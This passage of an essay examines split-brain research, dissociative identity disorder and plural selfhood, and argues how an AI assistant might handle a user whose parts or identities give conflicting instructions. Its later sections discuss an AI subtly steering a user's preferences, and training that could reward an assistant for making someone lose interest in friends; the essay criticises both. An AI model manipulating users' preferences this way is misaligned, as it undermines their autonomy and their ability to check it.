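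Neuroskeptic's *Split Brain, Undivided Consciousness?* quotes the paper's report that the patients felt in control of their whole bodies and noticed no other agent. This is weak evidence of undivided consciousness, since the speaking hemisphere might report the same thing even if the silent one were separately conscious.

Pinto, Villa and colleagues later tested one of the two, D.D.C., in *Visual integration across fixation* (2023). When he had to judge whether two shapes on opposite sides matched, he did no better than chance, yet he was highly confident on 52% of those trials, compared with 21% when both shapes were on the same side. In a second task, a square or circle appeared on one side, followed by a question mark or an X, and he had to report the shape if he saw a question mark. When the shape and the question mark were on opposite sides, he was right 68.7% of the time. Pinto and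 colleagues think he could no longer integrate information automatically but could still combine it deliberately.

The effect is modest, because someone who understood the question mark but didn't know the shape would still be right half the time. It could also come from cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere picks up bodily signals produced by the other, such as tiny eye or face movements. Pinto and colleagues reply that such cues probably carry no more than one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, but one bit is enough to distinguish a square from a circle.

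*Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) describes a patient, L.B., who could name any number from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but took longer for larger numbers. He said he counted silently until one of the numbers "stood out". Only his reaction times and this account showed that his speaking hemisphere hadn't simply seen the number.

Volz and colleagues offer two further explanations. The deeper pathways that surgeons leave intact could carry rough information about where something is, and each hemisphere has some control over the hand on its own side. When the words "hot" and "dog" appeared on opposite sides, another patient's left hand drew a fire and then a dog. He never drew a hot dog, so both words influenced the drawing without anything in him combining their meanings.

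The two camps describe the 2017 results differently. Volz and colleagues say that information about an object's location crossed between the hemispheres but information about its identity didn't, while the 2017 paper reports above-chance recognition of identity whichever way the patients responded. Researchers from both camps co-wrote de Haan and colleagues' 2020 review and agreed that the evidence couldn't settle how many conscious agents there are.

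They did propose a test that bears directly on preferences. A patient would freely choose one of four options and signal the choice by imagining a particular activity, while researchers used a scanner to try to read the choice from each hemisphere separately. If the hemispheres chose independently and at random, their choices would match only a quarter of the time. A much higher rate would suggest a single decision, though two hemispheres with the same tastes could also match often.

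### How much connection is enough?

Recent results favour the classic picture for complete cuts. Bekir and colleagues touched patients' fingers and asked them to show where with either the same hand or the other one. The three patients with a complete cut got 36 of 38 right with the same hand but 7 of 41 with the other, about what guessing would produce. At the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's symposium *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), Miller reported that some patients from this new group had done a version of Pinto's 2017 task with eye-tracking and showed no sign of unified control. De Haan defended the single-agent view at the same meeting.

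Time since surgery may explain part of the disagreement. The three patients were tested between six months and three years after their operations, while Pinto's were tested many years after theirs. Jarrett (2017), in *Looks like we're going to have to re-write the textbooks*, raises the possibility that the split is real but temporary.

The fourth patient, BT, kept about a centimetre of fibres at the back of his corpus callosum. His surgeon had meant to cut all of it but stopped because an artery was becoming congested. Bekir and colleagues expected BT to combine what he saw across the two sides and little else, but he got 10 out of 10 on the touch test with either hand and showed no disconnection on any other task. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, 2025) reports brain scans showing that activity in his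 two hemispheres was still coordinated. He had six years to recover, and nobody tested him soon after the operation, so his brain may have reorganized itself around the remaining fibres.

The hemispheres can coordinate their activity without communicating. In *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain* (2026), eight patients, six of them with complete cuts, watched films in a scanner. Their hemispheres became more synchronized than at rest because both were receiving the same film. Shared input probably also helps split-brain patients in daily life, when both hemispheres hear the same conversation and see the same room.

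### Counting minds

In 1971, the philosopher Thomas Nagel considered the possible answers and found a problem with each. If the right hemisphere has no mind, it is hard to explain how it follows instructions and picks out objects. If the patient has two minds, it is hard to explain why she acts like one person nearly all day. If she has one mind, that mind both knows and doesn't know that there is a comb in her left hand. Nagel concluded that such a patient has no whole number of minds. He also suspected that ordinary people are less unified than they assume.

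Nagel also considered whether patients have one mind in daily life and two during experiments. This would mean that an experiment can create a second mind, which seems strange. A reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* finds it less strange if a mind is a pattern of activity, because a pattern can divide when the hemispheres receive different information and re-form when they don't.

Parfit thought that a patient could have two streams of consciousness without being two people. He imagined dividing his mind during a physics exam, working on a problem in two ways for ten minutes, and then reuniting his mind to write up the better answer. It would be odd to say that two people had come into existence and then vanished. On his view, once we know what each stream contains and how the streams are connected, there is no further fact about how many people there are.

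Elizabeth Schechter's *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* (2018) argues that a split-brain patient has two minds, each of which thinks and acts, but is one person. In a post on The Brains Blog, she argues for two thinkers by comparing the patient to a correspondent whose replies each show an understanding of your latest message but never of several messages together. You would start to suspect that different people were answering. She argues that the patient is still one person because neither thinker can distinguish itself from the other when it thinks "I". P.S.'s answers fit this, because his right hemisphere gave the name "Paul", as his left would have.

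If the classic findings are right, Schechter's view describes P.S. best. It allows him two sets of preferences without implying that the surgeon created a second boy, but it doesn't determine which set an assistant should serve.

### If the hemispheres ask for different things

Suppose P.S. has an AI assistant and can apply for only one course. Aloud, he asks for drafting. When the assistant puts the question to his right hemisphere, he spells "racing". The rules that seemed possible for Mara give these results:

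| Rule | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|
| Speech decides | Apply for drafting |
| The latest instruction wins | Apply for whichever course he named last |
| The reflective part wins | Get no answer, since both replies are about a long-term plan |
| Each part has one vote | Face a tie |
| Act only if both parts agree | Apply for neither, unless both would rather have one of the courses than none |
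| Follow what he actually does | Wait and see which form he fills in |

Following the latest instruction is the worst of these options, because whoever decided which side of the screen to use last would also decide his career. Waiting to see what he does would favour whichever hemisphere usually controls his behaviour. Giving each hemisphere an equal vote makes more sense than giving equal votes to Mara's ambition and companionship, since nobody can add another hemisphere by describing him differently. But if Nagel is right, it may be a mistake to count two voters.

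If the veto covered only speech, the assistant could ignore a "no" that P.S. spelled out in Scrabble letters. Whether a refusal counts shouldn't depend on which hemisphere can talk, so the veto should cover any deliberate refusal.

Such refusals can be hard to recognize. In *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness* (The MIT Press Reader), Christof Koch describes a woman who held up two fingers of her right hand to show how many seizures she had had since her operation. Her left hand forced the fingers down. She later held up three fingers on one hand and one on the other, and her hands began to fight. Her left hand may have been correcting the number, objecting to the question, or doing neither.

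The assistant would do best to start by showing the question, both courses and both answers where each hemisphere can see them. P.S.'s hemispheres had different information during the tests, so some of their disagreement might disappear once they shared it. If they still disagreed, he could study drafting and go to races at weekends, which his ratings suggest would suit both hemispheres fairly well.

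The assistant should be more cautious when a decision is irreversible. If P.S. agreed aloud to another operation but spelled "no", the assistant shouldn't book it, and should tell his doctors about both answers. P.S.'s right hemisphere recognized his name, had likes and dislikes, and could express what it wanted to do. That is good enough evidence to take its refusal seriously, whereas Mara's wish for company gave no sign of being somebody who could be wronged.

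### What a surgical case says about ordinary people

BT's case is the main reason not to treat everyone as two people. If a centimetre of fibres is enough to remove every sign of disconnection, there is little reason to expect separate agents in people who have the whole bundle. Integrated information theory, the theory of consciousness that Koch favours, predicts that a single mind would become two at a particular moment during the cut, when the surgeon severed a few more fibres. BT's case is consistent with that prediction, but also with a theory on which unity fades gradually.

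LeDoux and colleagues wondered whether similar conflicts between mental systems occur in normal brains. A recent case report, *Hemispheric dissociation of anxiety and autonomic arousal during lateral visual field viewing*, claims that looking to one side can bring out a different emotional state in someone whose hemispheres are connected. The report covers one psychotherapy patient, and the only person who rated her emotions was a therapist who already expected the effect.

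The hemispheres also don't correspond to the parts that people usually describe. P.S.'s ambition and his desire for companionship weren't split between his hemispheres. Both hemispheres liked Liz, and they disagreed most clearly when one had information that the other lacked. Mara, by contrast, remembers at nine o'clock what she asked for at noon and why, so her assistant can't resolve her conflict by passing a message from one part of her to another, as it might for P.S.

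## Who decides for a person with dissociative identity disorder?

P.S.'s hemispheres sometimes disagreed because one had information that the other lacked. People with dissociative identity disorder report something similar without surgery. A woman who has it may give an AI assistant one instruction on Monday and the opposite one on Tuesday, and say that somebody else gave the first.

The disorder, once known as multiple personality disorder, involves two or more distinct personality states, or identities, that differ in how they think, feel and remember. The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, requires a marked break in the person's sense of self and of control over her actions, memory gaps that go beyond ordinary forgetting and, as *Channeling* notes, distress or trouble functioning. The diagnosis does not require anyone else to have seen her switch identities.

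The World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, treats memory gaps as typical of dissociative identity disorder but not essential to it, according to *Dissociative Identity Disorder and Partial Dissociative Identity Disorder* (Roepke, Priebe and colleagues, 2026). Partial dissociative identity disorder is a separate diagnosis for people whose other identities take control only rarely, briefly or incompletely.

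Estimates of how common the disorder is vary widely. *Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID* repeats the DSM-5 figure of 1.5% of American adults in a given year, which comes from one small community survey. A meta-analysis that Roepke and colleagues cite found 1.3%, which would mean more than a million people in Germany. Studies that looked for the disorder in psychiatric inpatients found it in 5–21%. Yet German psychiatric and psychosomatic departments recorded it in only about 0.12% of cases in 2023, even counting secondary diagnoses. Either clinicians miss most cases or the researchers' interviews, which rely on self-report, find too many.

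### Trauma or suggestion?

According to the trauma model, a child who suffers repeated abuse keeps the worst memories apart from the rest of her mind, where they become attached to separate identities. According to the sociocognitive model, a suggestible person who already has a mental disorder learns from therapists or the media to attribute her symptoms to different people inside her. She needn't be lying. *Fact or Factitious?* (Reinders, Willemsen and colleagues, 2012) quotes the psychologist Nicholas Spanos, who compared it to following the rules of a role. She behaves as if several people share her body and the one speaking doesn't know about the others.

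Patients' histories are the main evidence for the trauma model. *The Diagnostic Odyssey of Dissociative Identity Disorder* cites a figure of 95–97% for the share of patients who report physical or sexual abuse in childhood. These reports are mostly adults' recollections, but meta-analyses also link trauma to dissociation, the wider group of symptoms that includes memory gaps and feeling detached from oneself. Neither finding shows that trauma produces separate identities, because abuse contributes to many disorders.

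The sociocognitive model also has evidence behind it. Dissociative symptoms correlate with suggestibility, and the disorder is hard to find in children, although the trauma model says it begins in childhood. Roepke and colleagues report that in 2023 the German departments recorded no patients under 15 with it as their main diagnosis. Supporters of the trauma model can reply that clinicians often take years to recognize the disorder. They accept that therapy has produced some false cases but deny that it explains the rest.

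The two models are less opposed than they appear in the debate between their supporters. Trauma could cause the distress and detachment, and therapists and culture could teach some people to experience these as named identities. Researchers have recently proposed similar theories.

### Are the identities as separate as they feel?

Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally (2012), in *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder*, tested whether one identity recognizes facts that it reports not knowing. Patients answered questions about things like their favourite food and best friend, once in an identity that remembered their trauma and once in one that didn't. Two weeks later, the second identity memorized three unrelated words. She then had to press, as fast as she could, "yes" when one of them appeared on a screen and "no" for anything else.

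Some of the other words were answers that the first identity had given. If they meant nothing to the second, she should have rejected them as quickly as irrelevant words. The table gives the average time in milliseconds.

| Word to reject | 9 patients | 23 actors pretending to have the disorder | 27 other women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 462 | 471 | 449 |
| Other identity's answer | 487 | 497 | 452 |
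| Own answer | 491 | 525 | 480 |

The women in the last column had no other identity, so they saw extra irrelevant words instead. The patients took about 26 milliseconds longer over the other identity's answers than over irrelevant words, which suggests the patients recognized those answers. The actors, whom the researchers had told to hide any recognition, were also slower over those answers. The test can therefore detect shared memory, but it can't distinguish an honest patient from someone who is pretending.

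In *Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory*, Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues (2021) tested 12 patients with dissociative identity disorder. They told one of each patient's identities a story about feeding ducks in a park and another identity a story about shopping for clothes online, or the reverse. They then showed the first identity sentences and asked which ones described events in the stories. The patients recognized 35% of the sentences from the other identity's story. Actors pretending to have the disorder recognized 1%, people who had never heard that story 2%, and people who had heard both stories 88%. When the identities carried out tasks instead, such as tracing a dog or filling cups with water, the patients recognized 38% of what the other identity had done.

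The patients remembered too much to have complete amnesia, and they admitted remembering more than they would have if they were pretending as the actors were. Marsh and colleagues favour the explanation that a patient believes she can't reach another identity's memories, so she doesn't search for them, or she finds one and thinks it isn't hers. The samples are small and include only patients who can switch identities on request. The statistics are also in dispute, and in November 2025 McNally and Huntjens published a correction to another team's meta-analysis of these studies.

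Supporters of the trauma model draw their strongest replies from brain scans. Reinders and colleagues played recordings of neutral and traumatic memories to 11 patients in two identities, one that treated the trauma as its own and one that didn't, and compared the patients with 18 healthy women who had practised acting out two such identities. The patients' heart rate and brain blood flow depended on which identity was listening, in ways that the healthy women didn't reproduce. Those who were especially prone to fantasy simulated the patients' brain activity worse than the other healthy women did, although the sociocognitive model would predict the opposite.

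Reinders and colleagues show that a patient's reaction to the same memory changes with her state, though a large change of mood could have that effect too. Their conclusion that the disorder doesn't have a sociocultural origin goes too far, because they compared patients with healthy women acting for an experiment. Those women had no history of trauma, and they are a poor stand-in for a troubled person who has spent years coming to see herself as several people.

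In *Overt and covert processing of self-relevance information in dissociative identity disorder*, Strouza, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) compared patients with controls who included actors and 14 people with post-traumatic stress disorder. Participants saw words chosen for each of them and either judged whether a word concerned them or looked for a stray capital letter, as in "asSault". The 14 patients with dissociative identity disorder responded more slowly than the actors and the other controls. They also had more activity in frontal brain areas when judging whether words concerned them, regardless of which identity was in control. Strouza and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that patients mentally avoid their trauma. In a 2023 talk for the International Society for the Study of Trauma and Dissociation, *Behavioural and Neurocorrelates of Self-relevance Processing in Dissociative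 Identity Disorder*, the speakers similarly argued that "inter-identity avoidance" describes the problem better than "amnesia".

When an identity says "I don't know about that," she is therefore probably describing how things seem to her, but her statement is poor evidence that the information is inaccessible.

### Who committed the crime?

Courts have had to decide whether a person is guilty of a crime that one of their identities committed. In 1977, police in Ohio arrested Billy Milligan for raping three women. His lawyers said that two other personalities had committed the crimes without his knowledge, and the court found him not guilty by reason of insanity. He spent about ten years in psychiatric hospitals.

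Another Ohio court took the opposite approach in 1982. Robin Grimsley, charged with drunk driving, said that an identity called Jennifer had been driving. The court ruled that there was only one driver, and that it didn't matter which personality was in control as long as that personality was conscious and acting voluntarily. In 1993 a federal appeals court took a third view in the case of a woman who abducted a newborn baby. It held that a jury could consider an insanity defence if her main personality hadn't known what was happening, even if another one had.

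The legal scholar Elyn Saks, writing with Stephen Behnke in *Jekyll on Trial* (1997), argued that people with the disorder should usually be found not responsible for their crimes. If the identities are separate people, or close to it, prison punishes the innocent ones along with the guilty one. If they are parts of one person, that person is too divided to be responsible. Saks made an exception for crimes that all the identities knew about and went along with.

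Behnke and the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong later defended a different rule. They argued that the identities aren't people, so the court should ask only whether the identity in control at the time met the usual conditions for responsibility. Under their rule, the person is guilty if that identity understood that the act was wrong and could have refrained from it.

The memory experiments favour Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke, since identities that share so much knowledge look less like innocent people jailed with a guilty one. When a man attacks someone in a rage, nobody thinks that imprisoning him wrongs his calmer moods. But Saks is right that a person may have had little power to stop what she did in another state, which is a good reason for a lighter sentence or for treatment. Claims of amnesia should carry less weight. *Assessing the validity of amnesia in dissociative identity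 disorder* found that research didn't clearly support them, and forgetting a crime doesn't show what the person understood when she committed it.

### Consent and secrets

In 1990 a Wisconsin jury convicted a man of sexually assaulting a woman with the disorder. One of her identities had agreed to sex, but prosecutors said that he knew about her illness and had called up that identity in order to have sex with her. During the trial, the judge swore in several of her identities separately. He later ordered a new trial because the defence hadn't been able to have its own expert examine her, and the prosecutors dropped the case.

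The case shows why one identity's consent may not be enough. If other people can bring out whichever identity is most likely to agree, requiring her consent no longer protects her from them.

Medical law has no special rule for identities. An adult can generally consent to treatment if she understands the relevant information, can reason about it and can communicate a choice. She can also change her mind. If one identity agrees to an operation and another refuses it on the day, the patient is refusing, and the surgeon can't operate unless the patient lacks the capacity to decide. This protects her from unwanted surgery, but it also lets one identity block treatment that the others have wanted for months. If the treatment isn't urgent, a doctor can wait and discuss it with her several times.

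Therapists commonly treat the patient as one person. The International Society for the Study of Trauma and Dissociation's 2011 guidelines advise them to hold the whole person responsible for what any identity does, even if she says she doesn't remember it. The guidelines also advise against favouring some identities over others.

Confidentiality works in much the same way. It protects a patient from other people, and she has one medical record and one right to see it. A therapist who promises one identity to keep a secret from the rest is promising to hide something from the patient. The therapist may have good reason to be careful about when to discuss the secret, for example if it is a memory that she finds unbearable, but can do this without promising secrecy.

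### People who call themselves plural

Some people describe themselves as plural, meaning that several selves share one body, and don't consider this an illness. They often call the whole group a "system". This view is compatible with DSM-5, because the diagnosis requires distress or impairment. The founder of a nonprofit for plural people also argues against requiring amnesia for a diagnosis in Power to the Plurals' *10 reasons why amnesia shouldn’t be a diagnostic criterion for DID*, but accepts that many people with the disorder experience it. ICD-11 doesn't require amnesia. Some patients report that two identities are aware at the same time, as did the woman whose brain was scanned for *Non-traumatic fMRI of identity-state expression and switching in co-conscious DID*.

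Many plural people also want others to treat each member of the system as a person. The memory experiments don't rule out that each member is one, since two people can share information. But because the members share a body and most of their memories, it is harder to show that there are two subjects rather than one who feels like two. A plural person has authority over how her experience seems to her but less over how many minds produce it, just as P.S. couldn't settle that question by saying "I".

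The philosopher Stephen Braude argued in 1991 that each identity can have its own sense of "I", so that one identity experiences another's thoughts as somebody else's. But he did not conclude that each is a separate person, because the identities share a language and many skills, and they fit together in ways that he thought only a deeper, single self could explain. He also warned against assuming that the identities must have existed before the person divided, since division can create parts that weren't there before.

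Braude's position fits the experiments better than the claim that several people share one body, although shared abilities might explain the overlap without any deeper self.

### Which identity should an assistant obey?

Suppose a woman with the disorder has identities named Ruth and Claire. As Ruth, she asks her assistant to book an operation on her painful knee. Two days later, as Claire, she tells it to cancel.

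Obeying whoever is in control works well for small things. If Claire dislikes the fish that Ruth enjoys, the assistant should order Claire something else. But for the operation, the same rule could have the assistant repeatedly booking and cancelling it for months. It would also allow anyone who wanted her signature to wait until the identity who signs things was in control.

Majority voting is worse because, as with Mara's parts, the result would depend on how finely someone divided the person. The patients in Huntjens and colleagues' study reported between 4 and 39 identities, with an average of about 13. An assistant that asked "Is anyone else there?" might lead a patient to report more identities, each with a vote.

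Requiring unanimity for grave decisions often leads to no decision, though it sounds safer. If 13 identities each had a 95% chance of approving the operation, independently of one another, they would all approve only about half the time. With 39 identities, the chance falls to 14%. Forgoing the operation also affects both Ruth and Claire, because they share the knee.

The assistant would do better to treat Ruth and Claire as one person who hasn't made up her mind. It can show Claire the original request and Ruth's reasons, ask what worries her, and suggest postponing or talking to the surgeon. If she still refuses, it should cancel and, when she is Ruth again, tell her what happened and why. For a step she can't undo, such as giving away her savings, the assistant should wait until she has confirmed it on several days. She should agree to this arrangement in advance, preferably in more than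 one identity.

The assistant's memory poses a harder choice, because plural users may want a separate profile for each identity, with private conversations. Roepke and colleagues advise therapists to accept the patient's experience but avoid anything that develops the identities further, which separate memories might do. Their advice is cautious but unproven, since they found no solid evidence for any treatment of the disorder. An assistant can use the names a user gives her identities and remember what each likes to eat, while keeping one record of appointments, money and medicines. It should tell her from the start that what she writes in that record may be visible to her in any identity.

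### How much of this applies to Mara?

Dissociation varies in degree. On a common questionnaire scored out of 100, people with the disorder average 49 and the general population 8–12, NEJM Journal Watch reports. But the questionnaire also covers absorption, such as getting lost in a film, so Mara's score of 10 wouldn't mean that she had a mild form of the disorder.

Mara most resembles a patient with dissociative identity disorder in how she uses her memories. At nine o'clock, she could recall how pleased she was last week after an evening of writing, but she may not try, much as a patient may not search for a memory she thinks belongs to someone else. An assistant can help both by reminding them of what they already know.

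Mara, though, says "I asked you to keep me working" and "I want to stop", and means the same person both times. She doesn't switch between named identities or deny having made the noon request. Her assistant doesn't have to work out whether the woman who agreed at noon is the one now refusing, so it has no reason to make her confirm an ordinary change of plan on several different days.

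## Should an AI help a divided person become more unified?

So far, Mara's assistant has accepted her conflict as given and looked for an acceptable way to handle each evening. It could instead try to reduce the conflict, so that she wants the same thing at noon and at nine. This could happen through merger, where one wish absorbs or replaces another, or through cooperation, where all three wishes remain but no longer interfere with each other.

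### What conflict costs and what it is good for

In *Utilitarianism, Multiplicity, and Liberalism*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo describes the problems people have when their desires and beliefs change from one situation to another. They go back on decisions, act against their own judgement, let other people down, and enjoy things less because they half wish they were doing something else. On a bad evening, Mara has most of these problems at once. She goes to dinner, worries about her chapter throughout, and comes home with no pages written and little idea of what her friends said.

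Kulveit prefers unity for a different reason. *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* says that, other things being equal, it seems safer to align AI with people who are aligned with themselves. The essay doesn't elaborate, but part of the reason is clear enough. If Mara gave the same answer however her assistant phrased the question, the assistant couldn't determine how she spent her evening by choosing the phrasing.

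But a person can also be unified around something terrible. Huck Finn would have become more unified by losing his sympathy for Jim. Kulveit's remark gives Mara a reason to sort out her conflicts before she hands much over to an AI, but not a reason to let the AI sort them out.

Sebo thinks people should mostly tolerate their inner conflicts, for the reasons John Stuart Mill gave for tolerating different ways of life in a society. Someone who is playful with her family and cynical with her colleagues can find out which way of living suits her and do jobs that call for different characters. She is less likely to become dogmatic, because at home she will disagree with what she thought at work. If one part of her life collapses, she has others to fall back on. Sebo cites psychological studies for this last benefit, though a 2002 review of such research found mixed results.

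He argues that nobody knows in advance whether division or unity will suit a given person, so she shouldn't force one set of values on herself before finding out. This is a good argument for leaving Mara's ambition and her friendships alone. It is weaker for someone who has made and regretted the same choice for ten years, since she is no longer learning much by repeating it.

Tolerance has limits, and Sebo thinks a person's different sides should agree on a fair compromise. Suppose a woman thinks by day that she should be home by midnight, but at night thinks she should stay out until two. A fair compromise might be one o'clock, in which case her daytime self may bind her to leave then, but not at midnight.

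If "fair" means halfway, though, a side gains by taking a more extreme position. If the night self had wanted to stay until four, the compromise would have been two. The result also depends on how one counts the sides. If her love of music and her love of company count as separate sides, each in favor of two o'clock, averaging those times with midnight gives 1:20. Sebo offers his rule as only one possibility and accepts that some choices, such as whether to marry, leave little room for compromise.

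### What therapists have achieved

Internal Family Systems therapy aims to help a person's parts cooperate. Patients learn to notice when a part is active and to be curious about it instead of acting on its impulses. Later, they use their imagination to revisit the painful memories behind that part.

In *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems*, Ally, Tobiasz-Veltz and colleagues (2026) followed 30 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder who enrolled in 16 weeks of online group therapy with some individual sessions. Among the 24 who completed the study, symptoms fell, and patients became kinder to themselves and better at seeing thoughts as passing events. Those who changed more in these two ways tended to have a larger drop in symptoms. But the study had no comparison group, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the therapy. *A pilot study of an online group-based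 Internal Family Systems intervention* (Ally, Tobiasz-Veltz and colleagues, 2025), which included ten adults with both post-traumatic stress disorder and an addiction, has the same limitation.

A randomized trial by Nancy Shadick and colleagues (2013) gives firmer evidence, but about a different problem. They assigned 79 people with rheumatoid arthritis to nine months of the therapy or to education about their disease. The therapy group reported less pain and better physical function afterwards. These results suggest the therapy is useful, but they don't show that it works by reconciling parts.

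The 2026 study recorded no adverse events, but only 26 patients began the group. A harm that affected one patient in twenty would have about a one-in-four chance of not appearing in a group that small. A symptom questionnaire also wouldn't show whether looking for parts had led suggestible patients to report more of them.

Treatment for dissociative identity disorder can aim to merge a person's identities. The International Society for the Study of Trauma and Dissociation's 2011 guidelines call complete fusion the most stable outcome. They also say that many patients can't achieve fusion or don't want it, and that these patients may do well if their identities cooperate, though they may be more likely to relapse under stress.

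The evidence for preferring fusion is weak. In 1997 Joan Ellason and Colin Ross reported reassessing 54 of 135 hospital patients after two years. Twelve had fused their identities, and they had improved more than the rest. Fusion may have helped them, or patients who were already recovering may have found it easier to fuse.

*Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID* summarizes the field's first randomized trial, which included 59 patients with DID or a closely related disorder. All of them had individual therapy, and one group also attended 20 sessions on coping with dissociation. The changes below are in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean improvement.

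| Outcome | Individual therapy only | With group sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Daily functioning | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Dissociative symptoms | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Post-traumatic stress symptoms | 0.6 | −0.1 |

The group sessions helped slightly with daily life and may have held back progress on trauma. Both groups came to function better but remained about as dissociated as before, and 23% of patients dropped out. A helper can therefore do a divided person some good without making her less divided. An assistant might help Ruth and Claire with a shared calendar and notes that each can read. It should not promote fusion to either of them, since Ruth may long for it while Claire thinks of it as dying.

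### When a part is mistaken

In some conflicts, one side is acting on a false belief, so neither a merger nor a compromise is needed. In a 2019 essay on integrating disagreeing subagents, Sotala argues that conflicts can persist because the person never brings the parts' beliefs to mind together. The remedy is to do that without deciding beforehand which belief is right. Sotala connects this with the theory that recalling a memory briefly opens it to change.

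Sotala describes a case from the therapist Bruce Ecker and colleagues in which a man named Richard was full of self-doubt at work. Richard discovered that he expected people to hate him if he spoke confidently, as he had hated his domineering father. Then, in a meeting, a colleague confidently made a suggestion that Richard had kept to himself, and everyone welcomed it. When Richard held the expectation and this memory in mind together, the expectation lost its force. Laboratory evidence for this kind of change comes mostly from studies of simple fear memories and is more reliable in animals than in people, so its role in therapy remains a hypothesis.

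Suppose Mara turns down dinners because she fears that her editor will drop her book if a chapter is late. Her AI assistant could find the email in which the editor gave her another month. It should also show her any email in which the editor sounded impatient, or it would be favoring the part of her that wants to go to dinner. Losing the fear would remove one source of distress without taking away her ambition. But if she has no false beliefs and simply wants both to write and to go to dinner, more facts won't resolve the conflict.

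### Giving each voice its own chatbot

In *InnerPond*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a person's inner voices become separate AI agents. They tried it with 17 young adults in South Korea who were each choosing between two careers. The participants first answered questions about their personality, values, strengths, weaknesses and career options. A language model then used the answers to write about ten voices for each person, with names such as "Myself, Seeking Stability". The voices appeared on screen as lotus leaves in a pond.

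In a two-hour session, people edited their voices and arranged the leaves. They talked to some of the voices one at a time, then put two in conversation and either watched or joined in. Jeon and colleagues had dropped an early design that looked like a debate because it implied one voice had to win.

Nine people kept every voice the system had written for them, and twelve added some of their own. One man said he could see both sides more evenly than when he thought alone, when one side usually took over. A woman realized that she could pursue her values through policy contests as well as through a job. These reports are encouraging, but the researchers wanted to learn how people experienced the system, so they didn't measure whether it led to better decisions or less conflict.

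Two women found the gloomier voices tiring, and one complained that hers kept returning to anxiety and hesitation. This may be partly because the system's instructions tell each voice to keep its core identity even when the user challenges it. On Sotala's account, contrary evidence can change a fear, but a chatbot with these instructions will keep expressing the same fear, so the system is better suited to helping users listen to a worry than to helping them resolve it.

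One man at first denied that "Myself, Lacking Expertise" had anything to do with him. After talking to it, he decided he might have been anxious all along and too busy to notice. He may well have been right, but people in the choice-blindness experiments also adopted answers that weren't theirs, and the program he was arguing with had instructions not to back down. An assistant that writes a person's inner voices for her should make them easy to reject and ask again a few weeks later whether they still sound like her.

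### Putting a number on inner conflict

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran turn their measure of disagreement between layers of preference into a rule. They write *D*_*t* for the disagreement at time *t*, and allow an AI to follow a policy only if

Σ *γ*^*t* *D*_*t* ≤ *ε*

Here *γ* can make later disagreement count for less, and *ε* is the most disagreement the designers will accept over the whole period. The paper leaves open how to calculate *D*. If each layer ranks the options, one method is to count the pairs of options that two layers rank in opposite orders.

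Among Mara's three parts, ambition and companionship disagree about two pairs of options, book against dinner and bed against dinner. The other two pairings of parts also disagree about two pairs of options each, so *D* is 6, the highest possible score for three rankings of three options. Over ten equally weighted evenings, the total is 60.

If the limit is 40, an assistant that left Mara alone would break it. To comply, it would have to bring her average down to 4, which it could do by getting her desire for company to rank the evenings exactly as her ambition does. Kanwal and Tran describe *ε* as the amount of disagreement a system may cause, but their formula also counts the disagreement a person had to begin with. For someone as torn as Mara, the limit would therefore require the assistant to remove conflict it didn't create.

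Another of their constraints has the opposite effect. It limits the total gap over time between how a person's preferences would develop under the AI's policy and how they would develop under some baseline. Suppose Mara's desire for company would stay at a strength of 3 without the assistant, but the assistant's policy would lower it by 0.5 a week. Over four weeks the gaps would be 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which add up to 5. If the limit is 4, the assistant can't use that policy.

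The result depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran accept that doing nothing is a poor baseline for someone with an addiction, and suggest a human tutor as the baseline for teaching. For Mara, the baseline might be how her wishes would change if she talked things over with a sensible friend. Whatever the baseline, strict limits on both conflict and influence could leave the assistant with no permitted policy.

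### A simpler person is easier to serve

An assistant could benefit from making Mara less divided even if it didn't intend to change her. In the month when she wrote on twelve evenings, saw friends on twelve and went to bed early on six, a system that always predicted writing would have been right 40% of the time. If she lost interest in her friends and wrote on those evenings too, the same prediction would be right 80% of the time. Training that rewards an assistant when its predictions are accurate, or when users don't take back their requests, could therefore reward whatever caused her to lose interest.

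Kulveit and Hadshar's productivity assistant, which makes its user stop caring about friends and family, is an extreme case. In 2018, Kulveit had raised the related possibility that pressure to behave consistently might unify a divided mind by letting one part take over and wipe out the rest.

Armstrong once suggested that some steering might be desirable, because he expected a person to answer "no!" when an AI told her what she really prefers. He thought the AI might win her over by having her help construct her utility function. He added that maybe we would want the AI to subtly manipulate her preferences towards that function if we were confident it was fairly safe.

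A reader asked why anyone would want that. Armstrong replied that people's preferences are inconsistent, so a person would insist that her true preferences differed slightly from whatever the AI had found. The reader proposed letting her change the function. She might learn from the results if she was being capricious, but if she caught the AI manipulating her, she would trust it less and rebel more.

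The reader's argument is the more convincing one in this exchange, and Armstrong's own views strengthen the objection. He holds that people construct the function rather than discover it, so a person's refusal is one of the few signs that something has gone wrong. If the AI steers her until she agrees, the function becomes accurate only because she has changed to fit it.

*Mental subagent implications for AI Safety* (moridinamael, 2021) proposes a gentler approach, in which an AI would guide people towards the kind of realization that dissolves a harmful belief in therapy or meditation. The AI would count a desire as genuine if the person says she wants something before getting it and still says so afterwards. An AI tidying up human desires, moridinamael warns, might easily discard sex or competitiveness because many other parts of a person disapprove of them. But moridinamael also says the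 AI shouldn't simply tell people what it knows about them, which would leave them unable to check where it was leading them.

Asking a person both before and after a change is better than asking only afterwards. *Constructive Alignment* includes a test that relies only on the preferences a person has at the end. If an assistant had removed Mara's wish for company, the change would pass that test because she would evaluate it without that wish.

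### When help would be acceptable

Four conditions would rule out much of this: the person asks for help, the AI silences no part of her, she can undo the change, and the AI gains nothing from it.

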